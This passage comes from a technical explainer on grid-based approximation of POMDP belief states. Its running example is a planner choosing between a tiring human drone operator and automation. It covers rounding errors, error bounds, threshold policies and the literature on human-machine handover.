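| 6 | 0.588 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.479 | 0.8 | 0.50 or 0.45 | 0.48 or 0.47 |

Some cells in the last row have two entries because the result depends on whether the program rounds ties up or down. With a step of 0.05, the belief settles permanently at 0.50 if ties round up and at 0.45 if they round down.

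The belief can freeze because a rest lowers the belief b by only 0.05*b, and rounding cancels any change smaller than half a step. This freezes every point below 1 on a grid with step 0.1, and every point below 0.5 on a grid with step 0.05. The step therefore has to suit the slowest change in the model, here the recovery rate, but people usually choose a round number such as 0.1 without considering this. A step of 0.01 gets the belief below 0.5 at the tenth rest and requires 101 grid points. That is a trivial number, but the same step would require about 4.6 million points if the model had five hidden states instead of two.

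Interpolation avoids the freeze on the original eleven points. It gives the updated belief of 0.76 a weight of 0.4 on 0.7 and 0.6 on 0.8, and

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.76.

In the finite MDP, a belief of 0.8 has a 0.4 chance of dropping to 0.7 each time the operator rests. Individual paths through the grid move in jumps, and only 0.6% of them are still at 0.8 after ten rests. The average over all paths equals the exact belief after every rest.

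### Rounding after a photograph

Rounding can do harm even when the belief changes a lot. A photograph from the operator moves the belief a long way, so the belief is less likely to freeze, but rounding still shifts its average.

From 0.4, the exact next beliefs average 0.457. The rounded ones average

0.34 × 0.8 + 0.66 × 0.3 = 0.470.

Rounding raises the belief after a good photograph by 0.041 and lowers the other belief by 0.040. The good photograph is almost twice as likely, so the errors do not cancel. The average belief should rise by 0.057 because the work may tire the operator, but on the grid it rises by 0.070. Without rounding, it would rise that much if an alert operator tired with probability 0.117 per task instead of 0.094.

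Rounding makes the average next belief too high from some grid points and too low from others. From 0.2 it is again too high, at 0.310 when the exact value is 0.275, while from 0.1 it is too low, at 0.164 when the exact value is 0.185. A designer cannot correct for this by adjusting the tiring rate, because each grid point would need a different adjustment. Interpolation keeps the average exact in all these cases.

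### Why interpolation is optimistic

Even when interpolation keeps the average right, the value it gives is usually too high and never too low. This is because the interpolated value lies on a straight line between two points of the convex value function, as the textbook chapter *Offline Belief State Planning* explains.

The drone example with two tasks left and no discounting shows the size of the effect. At a belief of 0.57, the operator and the automation are almost equally good choices for the first task, and the exact value is 1.201 good photographs. The neighbouring grid points have values of 1.265 at 0.5 and 1.200 at 0.6. Interpolation gives

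0.3 × 1.265 + 0.7 × 1.200 = 1.219,

which is 0.018 too high. The error is large here because the curve bends at about 0.57. On a stretch where the same plan is best throughout, the curve is straight and interpolation is exact.

The higher figure is what the planner could achieve if it first received extra information about the operator. For example, a supervisor might give a hint that lowers the belief from 0.57 to 0.5 with probability 0.3 and raises it to 0.6 with probability 0.7. The average is still 0.57, so the hint is consistent with the original belief. But the planner could now give the task to the operator in the first case and to the automation in the second, and would do better on average. No supervisor gives such hints in reality, but an interpolating planner computes its values as if one arrived after every task.

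Yu and Bertsekas (2004), in *Discretized Approximations for POMDP with Average Cost*, build a related method on this idea, using a fictitious "optimistic" controller that receives extra information about the hidden state. They measure costs instead of rewards, so the optimism makes the cost estimate too low.

The extra information is greatest on the coarsest grid. If the only grid points are 0 and 1, interpolation treats every belief between them as some chance of knowing that the operator is alert and some chance of knowing that the operator is tired. The planner then chooses as if it will learn the operator's true condition after the next task, whoever does it. Yu and Bertsekas point out that this is the same as an older approximation called QMDP, which treats the state as visible from the second step onwards.

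In the drone example, with a discount factor of 0.95, the computed value of a shift that starts with an alert operator is 15.1 good photographs on the two-point grid and 13.9 on the eleven-point grid. Both are upper bounds, so the true value is no higher than 13.9.

This optimism can also distort decisions. *Offline Belief State Planning* warns that QMDP may poorly estimate the value of actions that gather information. If the model assumes that the operator's condition will be revealed anyway, the planner has no reason to give the operator a task just to find out. On the two-point grid, it switches to the automation as soon as the belief exceeds 0.29. On the eleven-point grid, it switches at about 0.5, because the hints assumed by the model are less informative and testing the operator has some value again.

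An upper bound is still useful because it shows the most any policy could gain. Nearest-point rounding does not guarantee one. Hauskrecht notes that it makes the value function piecewise constant, a series of flat steps that may lie above or below the true value function.

With three or more hidden states, several sets of grid points usually surround a belief, so the planner also has to choose among them. Lovejoy's method divides the belief space into small regions of equal size, which are triangles when there are three states. Each belief lies in one region and takes its weights from that region's corners. This fixes the weights in advance, as Hauskrecht's conversion to a finite MDP requires.

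### Uneven grids

A uniform grid covers beliefs that the planner will never reach as densely as those it reaches constantly. Several methods place the points where they are more useful. In *An Improved Grid-Based Approximation Algorithm for POMDPs*, Zhou and Hansen (2001) keep the regular pattern but vary its resolution, and report better results than earlier grid methods.

Hauskrecht instead adds points by simulation. Starting from a belief that gives one state probability 1, the method follows the currently best actions until it reaches a belief not yet on the grid, then adds that belief. On a navigation problem with 20 hidden states, 80 points chosen this way gave a tighter upper bound than a uniform grid of 210 points. Points chosen at random hardly improved the bound, partly because most fell in the middle of the belief space and did not help interpolate the beliefs that the simulated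 robot reached.

The decisions did not improve to match. In the same experiments, simpler approximations, including QMDP, scored better than the grid methods Hauskrecht tested. Hauskrecht's explanation is that a controller compares actions, so the shape of the value function matters more than its height. Nearest-point rounding distorts that shape into flat steps, and Hauskrecht's fast way of interpolating on an uneven grid makes it jagged. The experiments used a single maze with far more hidden states than most operator models have, so they are weak evidence about a grid over one probability.

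The grid points can also be reachable beliefs. *Remote Tracking with State-Dependent Sensing in Pull-Based Systems* (Tian, Zakeri et al., 2025) takes this approach for a controller that requests the position of a moving object from sensors. When the sensors return nothing useful, the belief evolves predictably, and the method keeps the beliefs along that path up to a chosen length. Longer paths gave better policies but took more computation.

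This approach suits a resting operator, because the beliefs 0.8, 0.76, 0.722 and so on could all be grid points and would need no rounding. The operator's own photographs are harder to handle, because each one splits the path of beliefs in two.

### Planning on the grid and tracking on the grid

Rounding can enter a system during planning, when a computer works out the table of values and actions before the shift, and during tracking, when the planner updates its belief after each task during the shift. The frozen belief in the table above is a tracking error, which occurs because each update starts from the last rounded belief. The tracker discards a small change every time, so the changes never add up.

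This error is easy to avoid by using the grid only for planning and tracking the exact belief while the system is running. With two hidden states, an exact update takes a few multiplications per task. Yu and Bertsekas note that Lovejoy's method, Zhou and Hansen's and their own all require exact beliefs at run time.

Saldi and colleagues extend the grid policy to beliefs that are not on the grid by using the same action for every belief that rounds to the same point. For a resting operator, a belief that started at 0.8 would round to 0.5 once it fell below 0.55, at the eighth rest. If the grid policy chose the operator at 0.5, the operator would be recalled two tasks earlier than with a threshold of exactly 0.5. This rounding error cannot build up, because the next update starts from the exact belief.

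Li and colleagues use *one-step lookahead* instead. The planner computes both sides of the Bellman comparison from its exact belief and uses the grid only to estimate the values of possible next beliefs. The immediate rewards and observation probabilities are then exact, and the switch between operator and automation no longer has to fall halfway between two grid points.

Errors in the table remain even when the belief is tracked exactly. With a step of 0.1 and nearest-point rounding, a belief that starts at any grid point up to 0.9 is rounded back to that point after a rest, so the operator never recovers in the finite MDP. Relieving the operator at 0.8 is then worth exactly 12 good photographs, the discounted total of continuing forever at the automation's rate of 0.6 per task. Interpolation gives about 12.6 because it includes the chance that the operator will return.

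Treating relief as permanent gives the planner a reason to keep using an operator who is probably tired. The policy from the rounded MDP uses the operator at every grid point up to 0.7. With interpolation, the operator and the automation are nearly tied at 0.5, and the automation is better from 0.6 upwards.

With exact tracking, the rounded policy brings the operator back too soon, which is the opposite of the error caused by the frozen belief. It relieves the operator at 0.8 and brings them back after only two rests, when the exact belief is 0.722 and their chance of taking a good photograph is 0.47. If the tracker rounds as well, the operator never comes back.

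## How much does a coarse grid cost in policy quality?

With nearest-point rounding on eleven grid points, the planner in the drone example goes on using the operator until the probability of tiredness passes 0.75. The best policy switches to the automation at about 0.5. This looks like a serious mistake, but it costs only about 2% of the reward. With a discount factor of 0.95, a shift that starts with an alert operator is worth about 13.86 good photographs under the best policy. The policy from the rounded grid earns about 13.59 if the planner tracks the exact belief and uses the grid only to look up the action. (If the tracker rounds as well, so that the belief freezes while the operator rests, the figure is 13.54.)

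The loss is larger as a share of what the operator contributes. The automation alone would earn 12, so rounding loses about a seventh of the benefit of having a person available.

### Wrong values, wrong actions and lost reward

A coarse grid can make the computed value of a belief differ from its true value, lead the planner to choose the worse action, and make the policy earn less than the best one when it runs. These errors are only loosely related, as two beliefs from the drone example show. The true values come from a calculation that treats the belief as continuous.

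| Probability of tiredness | True value | Value on the rounded grid | Better choice | Choice on the rounded grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13.42 | 12.73 | Operator | Operator |
| 0.7 | 12.62 | 12.04 | Automation | Operator |

At 0.2, the computed value is 0.69 too low. The operator's true advantage there is only about 0.05, but the planner still makes the right choice because the error lowers both sides of the comparison by nearly the same amount. If the error were the same everywhere, such as 5 added to every value on the grid, both sides would rise by 0.95 × 5 and no decision would change.

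At 0.7, the error in the value is smaller (0.58), but the choice is wrong. The automation is actually better by 0.11, but on the rounded grid, where rest has no effect at 0.7, the operator comes out ahead by 0.002. Rounding leads to the wrong choice only when the error in the difference between the two actions' values is large enough to change the sign of that difference.

Near a decision threshold the two actions are almost equally good, so even a tiny error can reverse the choice, but a single reversal loses little. Using the operator once at a belief of 0.5, when the automation is slightly better, loses almost nothing. The same mistake loses less than 0.04 photographs at 0.6 and 0.11 at 0.7. The total loss depends on the size of these losses and on how often the belief enters the range where the planner chooses wrongly.

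### A bound on the value error

Li and colleagues prove a bound on the first kind of error. The bound uses the *region* of each grid point, which is the set of beliefs whose computed value depends on that point. The region of 0.3 runs from 0.25 to 0.35 with nearest-point rounding and from 0.2 to 0.4 with interpolation, which gives 0.3 some weight at every belief in that range.

Let *e* be the largest difference between the true values of two beliefs in the same region. The computed value of any belief is then within

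*e*/(1 − *γ*)

of its true value. Li and colleagues write the proof for costs. For rewards, the main steps are as follows:

1. Give each grid point a deliberately low trial value, equal to the highest true value in its region minus *e*/(1 − *γ*).
2. Apply the Bellman equation once. Each possible next belief lies in the regions of the grid points that represent it, so their trial values fall short of its true value by at most *e*/(1 − *γ*). Discounting reduces this shortfall to *γe*/(1 − *γ*). The updated value of each grid point is therefore at least its true value minus *γe*/(1 − *γ*).
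3. Each grid point lies in its own region, so its true value is at most *e* below the highest value there. The updated value is then at least that highest value minus *e* + *γe*/(1 − *γ*), which equals *e*/(1 − *γ*). This is the trial value again, so the update has not lowered it.
4. Further updates cannot lower it either, and they converge to the solution on the grid. The solution is therefore never more than *e*/(1 − *γ*) too low.

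Starting from trial values that are too high gives the other half of the bound. With a discount factor of 0.95, *e*/(1 − *γ*) is 20*e*, as if the planner made the largest possible error at every task, always in the same direction.

In the drone example with rounding, *e* is about 0.22, the difference in value between beliefs of 0.05 and 0.15. The bound is therefore 4.4 photographs. The largest actual error is about 0.8, just above 0.15, where the planner uses the value computed for 0.2. Any method that gives every belief in a region the same value has a maximum error of at least *e*/2, or 0.11 here. In *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Bertsekas discusses Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's older version of the bound and knows of no example in which it is tight.

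The older version requires regions that do not overlap, so it covers rounding but not interpolation. Li and colleagues remove this restriction, but their bound makes interpolation look worse than it is. Interpolation makes the regions twice as wide, which raises *e* to about 0.44 and the bound to 8.7. Yet at a belief of 0.8, interpolation is only about 0.06 too high, whereas rounding is 0.54 too low. In *An Error Bound for Aggregation in Approximate Dynamic Programming*, a companion paper on ordinary MDPs, Li and Bertsekas (2025) explain that the bound depends on which states a grid point serves but not on the weights.

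The companion paper also gives a counterexample that shows why the third step of the proof needs each grid point to lie in its own region. Every region in the counterexample consists of a single state, so *e* is zero, but the computed values are still wrong.

### The one-site search

Li and colleagues test the bound on a search problem small enough to solve exactly. A site may contain a treasure worth 6.48. Each search costs 0.55 and, if the treasure is there, finds it with probability 0.13. The planner can stop at any time, and the discount factor is 0.99. An unsuccessful search makes the treasure less likely to be there, so searching is worthwhile only while its expected gain exceeds its cost, which means while the probability of a treasure is above

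0.55/(0.13 × 6.48) = 0.65.

When the belief was rounded to the nearest grid point, the computed costs came closer to the exact ones as the grid became finer. The error bound was well above the actual error but came closer to it at higher resolutions. Problems with more sites showed similar patterns.

With the paper's data, the bound is loose on a grid with step 0.1. The search is worth 2.11 if the treasure is certainly there and 1.41 if the probability is 0.95. Both beliefs belong to the region of the grid point 1, so *e* is at least 0.70. Dividing by 1 − 0.99 gives a bound of at least 70, more than thirty times the search's maximum value.

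Interpolation can only err on the optimistic side, so under Li and colleagues' bound the computed reward is never below the true one and at most *e*/(1 − *γ*) above it. The interpolated costs in the search example followed this pattern.

They also describe a way to reduce *e* without adding many grid points. The planner first roughly estimates the value function, then uses the grid only for the difference between this estimate and the true function. If the estimate is good, the difference varies little within each region. In the one-site search, a rough estimate from a grid with step 1/3 made the result nearly exact with only five grid points.

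### From value error to lost reward

If the planner chooses actions by one-step lookahead and no value it uses is wrong by more than *d*, a standard lemma limits the policy's loss of reward to 2*γd*/(1 − *γ*), which is 38*d* when the discount factor *γ* is 0.95. The rounded grid's largest error is 0.8, so the limit is about 30 photographs. This is too loose to be informative, because each task earns at most 1 and the discounted total for the whole shift therefore cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.95), or 20.

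Bounds calculated directly from the grid step have the same weakness. *Planning in POMDPs Using Multiplicity Automata* (2012) proves that the best policy on a grid with step *δ* loses at most 2*δ*/(1 − *γ*)³. With a step of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.95, this bound is 1,600.

Kara and Yüksel review a sharper result for planners that track the exact belief and look up the action at the grid point whose region contains it. In terms of rewards, the loss is at most

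2*K*₁*L* / [(1 − *γ*)²(1 − *γK*₂)],

provided that *γK*₂ is below 1. *L* is the width of the widest region, here 0.1. *K*₁ is the largest difference that the operator's condition can make to the expected reward of one task, here 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

*K*₂ limits how strongly the planner's next belief depends on its present one. A rounding error in the belief soon fades if *K*₂ is small but may grow from task to task if it is large, which is why the bound needs the condition on *γK*₂.

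Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2023), in *Average Cost Optimality of Partially Observed MDPs*, show how to calculate this constant from the model. When the hidden states are separate conditions such as alert and tired, the formula is

*K*₂ = *α*(3 − 2*δ*)/2.

Here *α* measures how much the operator's next condition depends on the present one. After doing a task, an alert operator is still alert with probability 0.906, while a tired one is alert with probability 0. With two states, *α* is twice the difference, or 1.812. The symbol *δ* now stands for the overlap between the results that the two conditions produce. Both conditions give a good photograph with probability at least 0.3 and a bad one with probability at least 0.1, so the overlap is 0.4. Then

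*K*₂ = 1.812 × (3 − 0.8)/2 = 1.99,

and *γK*₂ is 1.89, so the condition fails.

The requirement that *γK*₂ be below 1 fails because the operator's condition changes slowly. With the same photographs, it would hold only if the probability of being alert after a task differed by less than 0.48 between an operator who started alert and one who started tired. A tired operator would then need at least a 43% chance of recovering during a single task. Demirci and colleagues give a four-state example that meets their requirement, but its hidden state changes in most steps, unlike fatigue that lasts for many tasks.

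However, *K*₂ is only an upper estimate of the dependence, and the exact figure is easy to find for two hidden states. If two planners' beliefs differ slightly, the one that assigns a higher probability to the operator being tired also assigns a higher probability to a bad photograph, and its belief remains higher after either result. Because all the differences go in the same direction, the distance between the two sets of possible next beliefs equals the difference between their averages. That is 0.906 times the original difference when the operator works and 0.95 times when the automation does. The condition therefore holds with 0.95 in place of *K*₂.

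The resulting bound is still of no use at this step:

2 × 0.6 × 0.1 / [0.05² × (1 − 0.95 × 0.95)] = 492.

Even if the dependence were zero, the bound would be 48, more than twice the largest possible total reward. The actual loss is 0.27.

The bound shrinks in proportion to the step, so a planner can still obtain a guarantee by using a very fine grid. A step of 0.00004 brings the bound down to about 0.2 photographs. This takes 25,001 grid points with two hidden states, which a computer can handle easily, but would take more than 300 million with three.

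The bound is large mostly because the planning horizon is long. If the discount factor in the drone example were 0.3 instead of 0.95, the bound for a grid step of 0.1 would be 0.34 instead of 492. The theorem in *Adaptive Belief Discretization for POMDP Planning* (2021) applies to planners that search forward from a known starting belief. Because discounting makes later errors matter less, the grid can become coarser with each task further into the future. With a discount factor of 0.95, the permitted grid step doubles about every 14 tasks. The grid in the drone example cannot be coarsened this way, because the planner uses the same table for every task.

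### What refinement guarantees

Even if the bound is too loose to use, or its condition fails, the convergence result of Saldi and colleagues still applies. With finitely many hidden states and actions, the continuity conditions it requires hold automatically, so the result also covers an operator who changes slowly.

The theorem gives no rate. Saldi and colleagues explain that a rate requires a suitable limit on how the next belief depends on the present one, and that this condition is generally too restrictive for belief MDPs. Demirci and colleagues later gave a rate for cases where the condition holds.

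Even when the method converges, not every refinement helps. In the drone example, halving the step from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the rounded grid's estimate of the value at the start of the shift from 13.68 to 13.99. The true value is 13.86, so the estimate goes from too low to too high.

Several papers from 2026 extend these results to new kinds of problem:

- **Continuous time.** Demirci, Pradhan and Yüksel (2026), in *Near Optimal Finite Model POMDP Approximation of Controlled Diffusion with Partial Information*, study hidden states that drift continuously, as fatigue might. They divide time into short steps and then put the beliefs on a grid. The policy's cost approaches the optimum as both divisions become finer, again without a rate.
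- **Hidden states that never change.** Jeong, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Projected Dynamic Programming for Sequential Quantum State Discrimination*, bound the grid error for a planner that has a fixed number of measurements to identify an unknown quantum state. An operator's skill during one shift has the same structure, since it is hidden and roughly constant. The bound depends on how steep the value function is, and the number of grid points still grows quickly with the number of possibilities.
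- **Costs that depend on the belief.** *SLAM as a Stochastic Control Problem with Partial Information* (2026) analyses the error of a finite approximation when part of the cost depends on the planner's own uncertainty.
- **Long-run averages.** *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) uses a belief grid for problems without discounting. Its grid never turns a small probability into zero, so the planner does not treat an unlikely state as impossible. Ordinary rounding does this whenever it replaces 0.04 with 0.

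None of these results gives a useful number for a slowly tiring operator and a step of 0.1. Anyone who wants to know whether a particular grid is fine enough has to test it.

### Published comparisons of step sizes

Tests of how a coarse grid affects policy quality are rare, and they mostly compare values. Saldi and colleagues used a machine that is either working or broken, with a sensor that is wrong 17% of the time and a repair that succeeds with probability 0.9. They solved the problem on grids of 10 to 200 points, in steps of 10, and the computed costs converged. But they did not calculate the true costs of the resulting policies, which they considered intractable. Their discount factor was 0.3, so almost all of the total cost came from the first few steps. That makes the test much easier than planning for a shift in which a mistake can affect the next twenty tasks.

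*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compares value functions for belief-grid steps of 0.1 and 0.01. The simulated agent moves around a small grid world with two food sources. Either source may be empty, and the agent keeps a separate probability for each. Because the belief grid covers both probabilities, the finer step needs nearly a hundred times as many belief points. The comparison covers values, not the decisions based on them.

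### Halving the step

A more informative test looks at decisions and reward:

1. Solve the problem with the chosen step. For each visible state, such as each queue length, record the belief at which the best action changes.
2. Halve the step, solve again and record the new thresholds.
3. Run both policies in simulation, with the operator's hidden condition drawn from the model and the planner tracking the exact belief.
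4. Repeat until neither the thresholds nor the average reward changes by an amount that matters.

The table shows the results of this test on the drone example with nearest-point rounding. The rewards contain no simulation noise because they are calculated from the model, which is practical for a problem this small.

| Step | Computed value at the start of the shift | Belief at which the planner switches | Reward actually earned |
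|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.68 | 0.75 | 13.59 |
| 0.05 | 13.99 | 0.525 | 13.85 |
| 0.025 | 13.86 | 0.4875 | 13.86 |

The first halving of the grid step moves the threshold a long way and recovers nearly all of the lost reward. The second moves the threshold by about one and a half times the new step size and barely changes the reward. A step of 0.05 is therefore fine enough here, although its computed value is still 0.13 too high. A designer who looked only at the computed values might conclude that the results had not converged at all.

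The simulation in the third step needs many runs. Even if the automation takes every photograph, the discounted total has a standard deviation of about 1.6 from chance alone. With 100 simulated shifts per policy, the standard error of the difference between two policies would be about 0.22, almost as large as the loss from the coarsest grid. Li and colleagues use 1,000 runs per policy in their larger experiments, which would reduce the standard error here to about 0.07. Using the same random numbers for both policies usually reduces it further.

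Halving the step can still mislead if two successive grids share the same error. For example, nearest-point rounding keeps the belief about a resting operator from changing at steps of both 0.2 and 0.1. The upper bound from interpolation provides an independent check. On the original eleven points, the bound is 13.91 photographs from the start of the shift. The policy from that grid switches at 0.55 if the planner looks up the nearest grid point, and it earns about 13.84 photographs. It therefore loses at most 0.07 photographs relative to the best possible policy. This check requires solving the problem once on eleven points and evaluating the policy once.

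## When does the best policy choose the human, and when the automation?

On a fine enough grid, the best policy in the drone example is a *threshold policy*. The planner gives the next photograph to the operator while the probability that the operator is tired is below about 0.5, and to the automation when it is higher. Such a policy is easy to store and explain, and it does not switch back and forth as conditions worsen. *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (Gupta and Srivastava, 2022) warns that people may lose trust in a system whose recommendations switch too often.

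The threshold over a longer shift is 0.5, the same as in the single-task comparison, but only because the value of learning about the operator and the value of letting them rest nearly cancel. In the original model of Costen and colleagues, rest has no value, so the threshold rises to about 0.75.

### What moves the threshold

For a single photograph, the effect of other quantities is easy to calculate. Let *m* be the automation's probability of success on this photograph and *c* the cost of interrupting the operator, measured in good photographs. The operator may also be slower than the automation, so let *d* be the cost of that delay for each of the *q* photographs waiting. The operator is the better choice while the probability of tiredness is below

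(0.9 − *m* − *c* − *dq*)/0.6.

The table uses invented costs and changes one quantity at a time.

| Situation | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Original example (*m* = 0.6, no other costs) | 0.50 |
| Photograph that is hard for the automation (*m* = 0.45) | 0.75 |
| Photograph that is easy for the automation (*m* = 0.75) | 0.25 |
| Interruption costs 0.06 photographs | 0.40 |
| Delay costs 0.01 per waiting photograph, 10 waiting | 0.33 |
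| Delay costs 0.01 per waiting photograph, 20 waiting | 0.17 |

With 30 photographs waiting, the threshold reaches zero and even a fully alert operator is too slow to be worth using. Over a whole shift, the planner must compute a separate threshold for each visible situation, because each choice also affects the queue length and the operator's condition later on.

With three or more hidden states, the threshold becomes a boundary that divides the belief space into regions, one for each action.

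### When a threshold is provably best

In the model without recovery, the convexity of the value function is enough to prove that a single threshold is optimal. Using the automation forever is worth 12 good photographs at any belief, so the value is never below 12, and it equals 12 when the operator is certainly tired. A convex function takes its minimum on a single interval, so the value is 12 at every belief from some threshold up to 1. Above that threshold, the automation is the best choice. Below it, the value exceeds 12, which the planner can achieve only by using the operator.

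This argument fails when rest helps the operator recover, because the value of choosing the automation then also depends on the belief. The drone example with recovery has a single switching point, but this was found by computation and not proved.

*Threshold Structure of Optimal Policies in Restart POMDPs* (Avrachenkov, Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2026) proves a threshold result for a different situation, in which the controller sees nothing between interventions. The controller can leave a hidden process running or restart it at a cost, and restarting resets and reveals the state. The belief then depends only on the last observed state and the time since the restart. If the expected running cost never falls from one step to the next, the best policy is to restart once a certain time has passed. The proof uses value iteration and shows that, in every round, the cost of continuing rises with the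 elapsed time while the cost of restarting does not depend on it. Once restarting becomes the better choice, it therefore remains so.

The theorem is meant for machines and web crawlers, but it also applies to a change of crew. Suppose the planner can replace the drone operator with a fresh, alert one by giving up one good photograph, and nobody grades any photographs until the end of the day. A working operator only gets more tired, so the theorem's condition holds. With a discount factor of 0.95, the best policy is to replace each operator after eight tasks. Fixed rules like this did badly in the earlier examples, but this one is optimal because the planner has no information that would let it treat one operator differently from another. If each photograph is graded immediately, the time since the last change is no longer enough to decide when to replace an operator.

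Avrachenkov and colleagues also show that the waiting time is never longer after a worse starting state, provided that the states can be ranked from better to worse and a worse state now makes worse states more likely later. For example, replacements who arrived visibly tired would be due for relief no later than alert ones.

### Thresholds in the length of a queue

Gupta and Srivastava (2022) prove that the best policy switches between actions at thresholds in queue length. In their model, an operator works through a queue of similar tasks, such as bags at an airport scanner. For each task, a support system recommends working with high or normal care (which the paper calls *fidelity*), resting, or skipping the task. The operator's cognitive state runs from 0 to 1, rising with work and falling with rest. People work fastest at an intermediate level, which the numerical examples set at 0.6.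 They are bored below that level and overwhelmed above it.

For an operator above that level, the best action changes in a fixed order as the queue grows:

1. high fidelity;
2. normal fidelity;
3. rest;
4. skipping tasks.

Rest is not an option for an operator at or below the best level, so the order goes straight from normal fidelity to skipping. The order follows from how long each action takes. Every waiting task adds a fixed penalty per unit of time, so each extra task in the queue adds the largest penalty to the slowest action.

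The proof assumes that the queue is almost never empty. It also assumes that skipping is the quickest action and high fidelity the slowest, with rest and normal fidelity in between, and that these durations are far enough apart. If the durations are too close, the order may not hold. In one of the paper's examples, skipping is best at queue lengths between those for high and normal fidelity, and again at longer queues.

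The theorem also assumes that the system knows the operator's cognitive state, for instance from brain signals or pupil size. It therefore doesn't establish thresholds in a belief. The authors suggest using their policy within QMDP when the state is uncertain, but QMDP gives the planner no reason to find out more about the operator. (Their later mine-search planner does use a belief, and they computed its policy map on a grid.)

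### Probing with two tasks

The benefit of finding out whether the operator is tired is easiest to see when the operator's condition does not change between tasks. With two tasks left and a 0.55 probability of tiredness, as in the earlier comparison, the operator's chance of success at the first task is still 0.57, and using the automation for both tasks still gives 1.200 expected successes.

If the operator takes the first task, there are two cases:

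- With probability 0.57 the photograph is good. The probability of tiredness falls to 0.165/0.57 = 0.289, and the operator would succeed at the second task with probability 0.726.
- With probability 0.43 the photograph is bad. The probability of tiredness rises to 0.385/0.43 = 0.895, and the planner switches to the automation, which succeeds with probability 0.60.

The total is

0.57 + 0.57 × 0.726 + 0.43 × 0.60 = 1.242.

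The planner loses 0.03 successes on the first task and gains 0.072 on the second, a net gain of 0.042. With fatigue included, the total is only 1.22, so about half of the net gain remains.

A probe has value only if its result can change the next decision. When the belief is below 0.125, the operator remains the better choice for the second task even after a bad photograph. When the belief is above 0.75, the automation remains the better choice even after a good photograph. In both ranges, the planner learns something about the operator from the photograph but cannot use it with only one task left.

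When more tasks remain, the planner can use what it learns for longer, so probing a more doubtful operator should be worthwhile.

| Tasks left | Use the operator if the probability of tiredness is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.71 |

Being able to check the operator separately adds a second threshold. Suppose a perfectly accurate test of alertness is available before the two tasks and reduces the reward by 0.1 photographs. The planner should use the operator without testing if the probability that the operator is tired is below about 0.19, and the automation without testing if it is above 0.83. Between these thresholds, it should test, because the expected benefit exceeds the 0.1 photographs lost. A rule such as "test anyone who is probably tired" would waste tests on people who are almost certainly tired and miss many cases where testing would help.

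### Actions that change the operator

Rest is the simplest action that changes the operator, but models differ on its effect. Zhang and colleagues simulate human experts who tire only from the cases they are sent. The simulations leave out short-term recovery, so giving a case to the AI preserves the expert's present accuracy but cannot restore it. The simulated experts also become more accurate over their first cases before they decline, so a planner that considered only present accuracy might never give a new expert enough cases to warm up.

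The operators in the 2022 queue model can be underloaded as well as overloaded. When the cognitive state is low, the computed policy skips tasks until the queue is short and then starts the operator working. When the cognitive state is high and the queue is short, the policy has the operator rest. Lower workload therefore helps in only one of these cases, and a planner whose only hidden states are alert and tired cannot represent the difference.

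Withholding advice can also change how likely a person is to follow later advice. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) models a person who makes a series of decisions with an AI adviser that is always right. The hidden state is the person's *engagement*, the probability that they follow the advice. If the advice is redundant because the person would have been right anyway, engagement falls by 30%. It moves 30% of the way towards 1 if the advice prevents a mistake, or if the person makes a mistake without the advice or after ignoring it.

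The person is always right in familiar situations. In unfamiliar ones, they are always right when engaged and right 30% of the time when disengaged. Each piece of advice multiplies engagement by 0.7, so five pieces in familiar situations reduce it from 1 to 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. If the next situation is unfamiliar, the person decides correctly with probability 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.3, or about 0.42. The probability would have been 1 if the adviser had stayed silent until then.

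Steyvers and Mayer's planner observes whether the situation is familiar and whether each decision was correct, but not whether the person followed the advice. It divides engagement into 20 bins, each a hidden state. A belief assigns a probability to each bin, and a grid of beliefs with probabilities in steps of 0.1 would have about 20 million points. Instead of using a grid, the planner searches forward from its current belief. For each action, it updates the belief for every possible result, and it repeats this up to a fixed horizon.

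In a simulation of 100 decisions, with the situation switching between familiar and unfamiliar every 20 decisions, the user was right 91% of the time with the planner, 85% with constant advice and 77% with no advice. The 77% must be partly due to luck, since the expected accuracy without advice is at most 72% in that arrangement. The planner's advantage over constant advice is smaller in the simulations with varied settings.

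| Setting | Planner | Always advise | Never advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 86.6% | 83.6% | 65.1% |
| Engagement changes by 10% instead of 30% | 87.0% | 80.9% | 65.1% |
| Situation changes half the time | 77.1% | 76.9% | 65.3% |
| User is right 80% of the time in familiar situations | 78.2% | 78.2% | 55.1% |

In the last row the planner always advises, because even in familiar situations the user makes enough mistakes to find the advice useful.

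The gain may not come from inferring engagement. In every setting where the planner beat constant advice, it gave advice about half the time, and about half the situations were unfamiliar. A rule that advised only in unfamiliar situations would also give advice about half the time, without tracking anything hidden. Steyvers and Mayer did not compare the planner with that rule. They also have no behavioural data yet, so whether real people disengage in this way is still untested.

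### When a machine should ask for help

A machine can also start the handover itself. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy*, Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues plan for robots exploring places with areas too complex or risky for them to handle alone. The plan specifies what the robot should do, when it should request a supervisor's attention, and when it should transfer control. Requesting attention separately is useful because a supervisor who is already watching can take over sooner.

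The machine's success rate may also be unknown. The drone example fixes it at 0.6, but the threshold depends on it as much as on the operator. In Basich, Svegliato and colleagues' *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, the machine uses human feedback to learn where it is competent and adjusts its level of autonomy to match. Asking for help can also affect how much a person trusts the machine, and some planners treat that trust as another hidden state.

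### Alerting a driver before a handover

A driver who is reading or watching a film cannot take over at once. Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016), in *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, therefore treat a handover as a process that may fail. Their car can drive itself only on some roads, such as well-mapped ones, and must return control to the driver before it leaves them.

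A POMDP manages the handover. Its state contains the time remaining, the last message sent and the driver's condition, which noisy sensors monitor. The car can send increasingly persistent messages, or abort the handover and pull over. Solving this POMDP gives the probability that a handover succeeds in each situation, and a route planner uses these probabilities to choose roads.

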